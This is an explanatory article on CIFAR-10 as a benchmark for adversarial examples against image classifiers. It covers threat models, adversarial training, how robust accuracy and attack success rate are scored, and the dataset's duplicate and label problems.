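# CIFAR-10 as a benchmark for adversarial examples

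## Adversarial examples and how they are scored

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. It came out in 2009 as a test of image recognition and later became the usual benchmark for measuring how well image classifiers withstand adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Similar-looking percentages from different papers often can't be compared directly, because they depend on what the attacker may change and which images each paper counts.

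Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used handwritten digits, large photographs from ImageNet and images from YouTube, but not CIFAR-10. In every network they studied, they could change the prediction with alterations a person would hardly notice. On the digits, about half the predictions were still correct when random noise was so heavy that people could barely read the images, but none were correct after far smaller changes chosen by optimisation.

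### Classifier, loss and gradient

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, representing the red, green and blue values of each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The scores for a given image depend on the function's weights, which are typically millions of adjustable numbers.

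The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true class $y$. It is close to zero when the right class gets nearly all the probability, and it grows as probability moves to other classes. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small increase in each weight.

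The gradient of the loss can also be calculated with the weights fixed and the image allowed to vary. It then gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, whether increasing or decreasing that value raises the loss, and how steeply, which is most of the information an attacker needs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the loss in the same direction add up to a large effect. The changes in random noise are not aligned in this way, so their effects mostly cancel out.

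### The formal definition

Take an image $x$ of true class $y$ and add a list of changes $\delta$, one for each colour value. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \ne y .$$

The first condition keeps the change small by requiring its size, measured in a chosen norm, to stay within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The second requires that a class other than the true one now has the highest score. The altered colour values must also stay in the valid range, between 0 and 1.

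The formula leaves out the assumption that $x+\delta$ still shows an object of class $y$, and the definition includes no check for this. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for defended classifiers, relies on budgets that earlier work set low enough to preserve the true label. Papers also differ on whether the classifier must have got the original image right before the altered one counts as an adversarial example, a small disagreement that also arises when they compute scores.

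Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. Suppose an image has only three colour values, each from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them by +3, −4 and 0.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (+3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L0 | number of values that changed at all | 2 |

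Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker may change every value in the image, but only slightly, which tends to produce a faint grain over the whole image. An L0 limit lets the attacker change only a few values, but by any amount. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. For example, if all 3,072 values shift by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 55 times its L-infinity norm.

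Most work on CIFAR-10 uses the L-infinity norm, usually with a budget of 8/255, or the L2 norm. Testing only with these can miss weaknesses. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands changes spread across the image can be much weaker against sparse ones. None of the norms matches human perception very well, either. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and used the standard norms largely because existing work did.

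### What the attacker wants and knows

The norm and the budget define only what the attacker may do, while a full threat model also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on stating a threat model because, without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

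An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "truck" for a photograph of a cat. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the untargeted goal should be easier. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn can still help an untargeted attack, because many untargeted searches lower the score of the true class while targeted searches raise the score of a chosen wrong class, and the two can end at different images.

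In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and knows how any defence works. Black-box attackers have less information, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, group them by what they can obtain. Some can query the model and read its output probabilities, while others see only the predicted class. A third group attacks without querying the model. They train a substitute on the same data and craft images that fool it, which often fool the target model too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the assumptions behind "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" differed slightly from paper to paper.

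White-box access gives the attacker the model's weights, which real attackers rarely have. One argument for it comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent knows the system and keep only a replaceable key secret. Another is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, while a model that withstands every black-box attack may still be vulnerable to a white-box one.

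Assumptions about the attacker's access to a network can change its measured accuracy by about forty percentage points, even at the same perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The strongest white-box attack left the network 45.8% accurate. Attacks built on a separately trained copy left it between 64.2% and 78.7% accurate, depending on the method. Attacks built on a copy without the defensive training left it about 86% accurate, only slightly below its accuracy on unaltered images.

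### Adversarial training

The defensive training in that experiment was adversarial training, which remains the basis of the strongest defences on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples in 2014, with handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea down as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

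Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The inner half is an attack: it holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss on an image the most. The outer half adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst-case losses. For each batch of images, a training program runs a few gradient steps to alter each image so that its loss rises, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the ten steps now common, one round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

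If the inner half could be solved exactly, a low value for the whole expression would guarantee a low loss for every permitted change. There is no practical way to do this for networks of this kind, because the loss has many separate peaks and a gradient search climbs whichever is nearby. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, while granting that an isolated higher peak could still exist. The result is decent evidence about gradient-based search, but it does not prove that the loss is low for every permitted change.

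A poor inner search makes the training fail. When the same group trained networks at the full budget with a crude single-gradient-step attack, the networks fitted the narrow set of images it produces and showed no robustness against a multi-step attack.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, reports that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap but that it is still substantial.

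### Three scores and their denominators

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as wrong here, since leaving it unchanged is always within the budget.

Robust accuracy measures the worst case for each image, so random testing can't replace it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary would deliberately search for it.

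For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies afterwards. The choice of denominator affects the result. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model correctly classified 9,368 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images before the attack and 7,371 after it, so the attack turned 1,997 right answers into wrong ones. That is 21.3% of the images the model first got right, but 20.0% of all test images.

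| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 9,368 / 10,000 | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Error rate under attack | 2,629 / 10,000 | 26.29% |
| Attack success rate, over images first classified correctly | 1,997 / 9,368 | 21.3% |
| Newly wrong images, over all images | 1,997 / 10,000 | 19.97% |

The 632 images that the model misclassified before any attack account for the gap between 26.29% and 19.97%. In general, attack success rate equals one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that it equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%.

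Papers use different denominators for attack success rate, so readers need to check the formula when a paper reports one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples and treats the result as one minus robust accuracy, which is correct only if images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. Dong and colleagues divide by all images only when the attack is targeted.

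Attack success rate is useful because it separates resistance to attack from accuracy on clean images. *RobustBlack* uses it for this reason, since the models it compares differ in clean accuracy. But the metric can reverse a ranking by robust accuracy. For example, a model with 95% clean and 70% robust accuracy classifies more images correctly under attack than a model with 80% and 65%. The second model still has the lower attack success rate, 18.75% against 26.3%, mainly because it had fewer correct classifications to lose.

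An attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its answers, but it is right on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into predicting a single class in this way when trained against a strong attack.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

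True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. There are too many permitted changes to check them all. Even if colour values change only in whole steps, a budget of 8 out of 255 allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values, or roughly $10^{3780}$ possible versions of a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, meaning that no known method avoids a running time that grows explosively as the problem grows.

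Researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Missed examples can only raise the measured score, so it is either equal to the true score or too high.

Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step white-box attack, 50.0% with seven steps, and 45.8% with twenty. The network and the perturbation budget were the same in each attack, so the decline from 56.1% to 45.8% came from a better search for adversarial examples.

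Several attacks together give a tighter bound than any one of them if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks 40 images in a hundred and another breaks 30, with 10 in common. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 60% and 70%. Together they break 60 different images, so the combined robust accuracy is 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count, but note that the strongest single attack often comes close to it in practice.

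Certification methods give lower bounds on robust accuracy by proving, for a particular image, that no permitted change alters the prediction. The proofs hold only for the images tested, and the bounds are often far below the accuracy to which any attack can reduce the model, especially for models not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues therefore left lower bounds out of their leaderboard and report only upper bounds, mainly from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

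It is hard to tell how loose those upper bounds are, because a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack offers no way to tell which. They assembled alternative sets of attacks and tested them on 13 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, judging each set by how small a change it needed to cause errors. Their set did as well as AutoAttack or better on 12 of the 13 models for L2 changes, and on up to 10 for L-infinity changes. They estimate the worst case from the best result across a large pool of known attacks, so an attack outside the pool could still lower the estimate.

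## The images and labels in CIFAR-10

Every robust accuracy score on CIFAR-10 is calculated from the same 10,000 test photographs, so faults in the photographs or their labels affect the score however good the attack is. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created the dataset and named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) introduced the dataset, but the report is mostly about learning useful features from millions of unlabelled pictures. Krizhevsky needed a smaller set with reliable labels to check whether those features helped a classifier.

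### Classes and files

The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images each. Of the 60,000 images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has 1,000 images from each class, so each class counts for a tenth of any score.

No image belongs to two classes. Krizhevsky explains on the official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, that "automobile" covers sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, while "truck" covers only big trucks. Neither class includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes. Leaving them out makes it easier to assume that each image has one true class, an assumption that the definition of an adversarial example requires.

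Some of the remaining classes still look alike at this size. One of Krizhevsky's first classifiers often labeled cats as dogs but seldom labeled animals as vehicles, except for the occasional bird labeled as a plane. An attack that changes the prediction from cat to dog lowers robust accuracy as much as one that changes it from cat to truck.

The data come in versions for Python, Matlab and C programs. The C version consists of five training files and one test file, each with 10,000 images. An image and its label take up 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9, and the other 3,072 are the colour values, with 1,024 for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue, each stored row by row. Nothing separates one image from the next, so each file is 30,730,000 bytes long. One byte can hold a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why budgets such as 8/255 have 255 as the denominator.

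### From search results to labelled photographs

The photographs in CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection by researchers at MIT and New York University. They entered every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, into several image search engines. For each noun they kept up to about 3,000 results and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The search term served as a rough label for each picture, but image search was so unreliable that many pictures had little to do with it.

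Krizhevsky and his colleagues paid students to clean up part of the collection. Each student received one class and looked through the pictures that a search engine had returned for that word and for narrower WordNet terms. For "ship", these terms included "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". The students removed pictures that did not fit their class, rather than sorting pictures into the ten classes. They earned a fixed hourly rate, so they had no financial incentive to rush.

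The students' instructions were to keep a picture only if they would be quite likely to name the class when asked for the main object in it. Wrongly keeping a picture was a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one. Students had to reject line drawings, cartoons, and pictures with several equally prominent objects, even if all the objects were of the right class. They were to keep pictures with unusual viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden objects if the object was still recognisable. The researchers then checked every label themselves.

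The sheet also told students not to worry much about duplicates, because the researchers would remove them later. The researchers measured the L2 distance between images and discarded those that were too close together, using a threshold loose enough to catch copies re-saved as JPEGs. They then split the images at random into training and test sets.

The classes are less varied than their names suggest. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced every image back to its search term and found that 25 terms per class account for more than 95% of the dataset. The most common term for airplanes is "stealth bomber", and the third most common is "stealth fighter".

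### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported that the labels in 80 Million Tiny Images included racist and misogynistic slurs. The collection also held offensive pictures. Its creators took it offline and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

CIFAR-10 contains only pictures that people had reviewed, from ten harmless classes, and its files are still available on Krizhevsky's page. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page lists the dataset under a Creative Commons licence and includes a warning that pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information.

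The withdrawal of Tiny Images makes CIFAR-10 harder to repair. Two groups had already used leftover Tiny Images pictures to build cleaner or newer test sets, and both followed the original instruction sheet to choose them. Anyone repeating that work now would need the Tiny Images collection, which its creators have asked people to delete.

### Near-duplicates in the training and test sets

Pixel distance misses many duplicates. Cropping a photograph slightly differently or shifting its colours changes nearly every colour value, so the L2 distance between the two versions can be large even though they look like the same picture. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, therefore compared images using the features of a small network they had trained on the CIFAR-10 training images. For each test image, they found the training image with the most similar features. One person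 then checked the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after twenty in a row were different pictures.

This search found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. Most of the duplicates were the same photograph processed differently, and none were exact copies.

Other counts of duplicates are higher. Recht and colleagues looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each test image under two measures of similarity and counted about 800 near-duplicates, or 8% of the test set. In *Watertight Data Splits*, a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Whitton (2025) reports more duplicates in the test set that Barz and Denzler had cleaned, and puts the known total at 482. Barz and Denzler examined only the nearest training image to each test image and stopped early, so their figure is probably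 an undercount.

A network that has memorised its training images can classify these test images largely from memory. A ResNet-110, a common network design, misclassified none of the test images with training duplicates, but 5.3% of the whole test set. To remove this advantage, Barz and Denzler replaced all 325 duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR-10. The error rates of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and only two of the six swapped places in the ranking.

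Memorisation explains only part of that rise. The ResNet-110's error rate went from 5.26% to 5.77%, which is 51 extra mistakes, all among the 325 replacement images because nothing else changed. The network therefore got at least 16% of the replacements wrong, against about 5.4% of the images that stayed. The replacements seem to have been harder than the average CIFAR-10 image, even though Barz and Denzler followed the original instruction sheet.

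Neither group attacked the duplicates, but it is possible to work out how much they could inflate a robust accuracy. Let $d$ be the share of test images with a duplicate in the training set and $R$ the measured robust accuracy. In the extreme case, the model withstands the attack on every duplicate. Its robust accuracy on the other images is then $(R-d)/(1-d)$, and the duplicates have raised the score by

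$$R-\frac{R-d}{1-d}=\frac{d\,(1-R)}{1-d}.$$

The table applies this to two models from the previous section: Mądry and colleagues' network (45.8% robust accuracy) and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model (73.71%).

| Count of training duplicates | Most they could add at 45.8% | Most they could add at 73.71% |
|---|---|---|
| 286 (Barz and Denzler) | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 482 (Whitton) | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
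| 800 (Recht and colleagues) | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |

The duplicates can raise a weaker model's score more, because it fails on more of the other images. These are upper bounds, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Adversarial training protects a small region around each training image, and a copy with a different crop or colour balance lies far outside that region. A model may easily recognise such a copy but still misclassify it under attack. Models trained on the same images also share the advantage, so the differences between their scores should change less than the scores themselves.

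### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes that had survived the original checks. They compared each test image's label with the predictions of a network that had not trained on that image, and flagged 275 images whose labels seemed unlikely. Five online workers then looked at each flagged image and said whether they saw the official class, the network's predicted class, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the official class alone.

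Of the 275 labels, 54 failed this test, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of those images, most workers agreed on the network's alternative, so the label is clearly wrong and has a clear replacement. The other 36 images are hard to make out. Most workers saw neither class in 4 of them, and no answer had a majority in the remaining 32.

Fifty-four doubtful labels can change a model's robust accuracy only slightly. Bartoldson and colleagues' model withstood attack on 7,371 images. If it failed on all 54 doubtful images, dropping them would raise its score from 73.71% to 74.11%. If it matched the wrong label on all 54, dropping them would lower the score to 73.57%. The true effect is probably closer to the first case, because a robust model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong.

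The count of 54 is a lower limit, because the workers saw only the images that the network had flagged. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts examine a sample of unflagged images, which raised their estimate of wrong labels from 6% to nearly 20%. They did not repeat this check for CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 count rose by the same factor, wrong labels could shift a score by just under two points at most. The real undercount is probably smaller, because CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, while ImageNet has a thousand, many of which are easy to confuse.

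Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of 13 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the mislabelled images alone, though, the smaller VGG-11 was more accurate than the larger VGG-19 under the corrected labels. The researchers calculate that the share of such images in the test set would have to rise by about 5 percentage points before VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 overall.

### What people see in the same pictures

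An image can be hard for people to identify even when its label is defensible. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this difficulty for the whole test set in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 online workers to sort 200 images each into the ten classes, with no time limit. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on those trials. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per test image.

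The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are hard to see. People make few mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly different objects, so with such photographs they would have learned little from a small number of answers. CIFAR-10 also has more images near the border between two classes than datasets whose makers picked good examples of each category.

Still, people agree with the official label on most of the pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the CIFAR-10H answers to give every test image an uncertainty score, which is low when people's answers match the official label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The paper also found that the images networks misclassify tend to have higher scores than a random sample, so some of the networks' mistakes are on images that people also find hard to label.

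This limits how many failures under attack can be due to unclear images. Bartoldson and colleagues' model failed on 2,629 test images, and fewer than 2,000 test images have an uncertainty of 0.1 or more. Even if the model failed on all of those, over 600 of its failures would be on images that people find clear before any attack. The number should be much higher, since people still favour one label for most of the uncertain images and the model probably got many of them right. Whether people can still recognise the images after an attack is a separate question, discussed with the leaderboard scores.

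Ho-Phuoc (2018) tested people on the dataset in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* and found that some images that are easy for people are hard for networks. He concluded that recent networks recognise the objects very well but still generalise far less well than people do.

Peterson and colleagues then trained networks on the spread of human answers instead of a single correct label, and report that this made the networks more resistant to attack. The result predates AutoAttack, so it is weaker evidence about robustness than about human disagreement. The human answers are still used as labels, and TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes them among its ready-made datasets.

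### A second test set from the same source

The largest measured discrepancy appears when researchers keep the classes and the procedure but use new photographs. Recht and colleagues built such a test set of about 2,000 images, later known as CIFAR-10.1. One of them took the role of the student labeller. For each search term, this person looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images and then picked new candidates from Tiny Images, following the original instructions. A second researcher discarded pictures that seemed unclear. The group then sampled from the rest so that each search term had the same share as in CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates more strictly than Krizhevsky had. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

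All 30 of the classifiers they tested did worse on it. Common designs such as VGG and ResNet fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The group checked several explanations:

- Chance could account for little more than a point, given the size of the new set.
- Near-duplicates in the old test set could account for at most one point.
- New training settings for one network recovered only 0.6 points.
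- Adding half of the new images to the training data barely helped on the other half.

The obvious suspicion was that years of tuning on the same 10,000 images had produced models that suited those images in particular. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. They lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the comparison with more models and arrived at this fit, with both accuracies in per cent:

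$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7 .$$

They conclude that the new photographs are slightly harder, in ways that carefully copying the procedure did not control. The ResNet-110's results on ciFAIR-10 also suggest this. It misclassified about 16% of the replacement pictures, and a ResNet-110 in the CIFAR-10.1 study misclassified 14.8% of the new images.

This formula can't be applied directly to robust accuracy because it was fitted to clean accuracies between 83% and 98%. For the 45.8% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, it would predict 4.7%, which reflects extrapolation from a linear fit more than the network's performance.

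A safer estimate starts from clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' model scores 93.68% on the original test images, and the formula predicts about 85.6% on the new ones. If attacks still succeeded on 21.3% of the images the model classified correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy would be about 67.4%, some six points below the published 73.71%. That gap is far larger than chance would explain, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error on a score of 73.71% is about 0.9 points either way.

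The six points are a rough guess. The fit comes mostly from networks with standard training, and adversarially trained models may not follow the same line. The assumption about attacks is probably too optimistic as well. A model tends to be less confident on harder images, so a smaller change should be enough to make it fail, which would raise the attack success rate on new photographs above 21.3%.

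## Why attack and defence papers settled on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 played a minor part in the first papers on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues didn't use it in 2013. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues ran most of their experiments on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and used an ImageNet photograph as an illustration. On CIFAR-10, their one-step attack made a network misclassify 87.15% of the test images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The attack's budget was 0.1, but they had rescaled the colour values first, so this isn't directly comparable with later budgets such as 8/255.

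Two papers from 2015 gave CIFAR-10 a larger role. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters a prediction. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. They reported that the defence stopped most attacks on both datasets.

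Researchers were still using other small datasets at this point. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) used MNIST, CIFAR, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but larger images.

Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks broke defensive distillation, also used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents one attack for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms and, for each attack, shows a grid of CIFAR-10 images covering every pair of starting class and target class. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, which fit on a page, while ImageNet's thousand classes would give 999,000.

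*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, listed MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three most widely used image datasets for testing attacks. It recommended ImageNet, arguing that the other two were so small and simple that they were easy to attack and defend. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks were easy to attack, but they were not easy to defend. The best-known defence of that year still failed on more than half of the test images.

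### The 2017 challenge

That defence was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, who reported results for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under attack, even though the attacker could change each value only a tenth as much (8/255, or about 0.03). They called the MNIST network very robust and the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

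Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also invited other researchers to attack both networks. In *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they published the training code and network design in July but kept the weights secret. Contestants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The organisers then ran the secret network on these images and reported its accuracy. They had posted a digital fingerprint of the weights file at the start, so anyone could later check that the released file was the one contestants had attacked.

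The organisers released the weights on 10 December 2017 and opened a second list, for white-box attacks. The first entry, their own 20-step attack, reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. By August 2018, an outside researcher, Tianhang Zheng, had reduced it to 44.71%. A drop of only 2.3 points in eight months was unusual at a time when new attacks regularly broke published defences.

The CIFAR-10 challenge attracted less interest as a contest than its MNIST counterpart, at least in the black-box phase. All four entries on its black-box list are the organisers' own, while outsiders account for four of the eight on the MNIST list. If the challenge helped make CIFAR-10 the standard, it probably did so more through its published code and weights than through the competition.

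### Why MNIST came to look too easy

MNIST was the obvious alternative, since it needed even less compute and was just as familiar. But its digits are nearly black and white, which makes it a weaker test. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in a 2014 footnote that each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink".

Suppose a blank pixel has the value 0 and an inked pixel the value 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower an inked one to no less than 0.7, so rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers the original image exactly. This defence works for any budget below 0.5. Above 0.5, no defence can work, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

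Rounding doesn't protect a colour photograph, because its pixel values are spread over the whole range and many lie close to any cut-off. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move a value of 126 anywhere between 118 and 134, and so to either side of a cut-off at 127.5. Rounding would also destroy most of the shading that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network had learned something close to this trick. Its first layer had 32 filters, but only three of them did anything, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales each pixel value $x$, subtracts a constant, and replaces negative results with zero:

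$$\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta).$$

The output is zero for every $x$ below $\beta/\alpha$, so a blank pixel has no effect on the rest of the network, even after an attack with a budget smaller than $\beta/\alpha$.

If the network relies on such cut-offs, its accuracy should collapse once the attack budget exceeds them. A test in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018), which proposed a different defence, fits this explanation. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group was 93.71% accurate under a multi-step attack with a budget of 0.3, the budget used in its training, but only 0.02% accurate with a budget of 0.4.

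But thresholding can't be the whole explanation. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple gradient attack fooled it on every test image. One possible reason is that real digits have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, which an attacker can still push across a threshold. Adversarial training must also have adjusted the later layers to cope with that.

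Even so, the finding made MNIST results less persuasive, because a defence could do well by exploiting a feature of the digits that photographs lack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner likewise gave MNIST less weight when they re-tested published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If a paper claimed security on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked only the defence for the larger dataset.

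MNIST also left little room for improvement. The white-box list in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) opened in November 2017 with an attack that left the network 89.62% accurate. The best attack by August 2021 left it 88.00% accurate. Its clean accuracy was about 99%, so a better defence could gain about 11 points at most. On CIFAR-10 the gap was more than 40 points, which was large enough to distinguish good ideas from mediocre ones.

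### What ImageNet costs

ImageNet, the survey's preferred dataset, has none of these problems, but adversarial training, the defence that worked on CIFAR-10, took a lot of computation to run on it. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the work in one step of adversarial training in forward passes, where a forward pass means running the network once on an image to get its scores. Working back through the network to get the gradient for the image takes about one more forward pass' worth of work, and getting the gradients needed to update the weights takes about two.

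| Part of one training step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: ten forward passes and ten image gradients | none | 20 |
| Scores for the unaltered image, for use in the attack | none | 1 |
| Forward passes to compute the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Gradients to update the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Adversarial training with this recipe, TRADES, takes 27 / 3, or nine, times as much computation as ordinary training. The loss and weight-update rows double because the TRADES loss compares the network's outputs on the altered and original images. The seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues used a simpler loss and, by the same count, takes (14 + 3) / 3, or nearly six, times as much computation as ordinary training.

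Single-step adversarial training would take only about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, which would have been feasible on ImageNet. But at the full perturbation budget it gives no protection against multi-step attacks. Adversarial training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, its accuracy after adversarial training rose from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under attack.

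The same work takes much more computation on ImageNet. Networks usually take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. If computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, each step on one image takes 49 times as much. ImageNet's standard training set also has about 1.28 million images, nearly 26 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000. In the table, 1 is the computation needed for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set with ordinary training.

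| One pass through the training set | Ordinary training | Ten-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | about 1,250 | about 11,300 |

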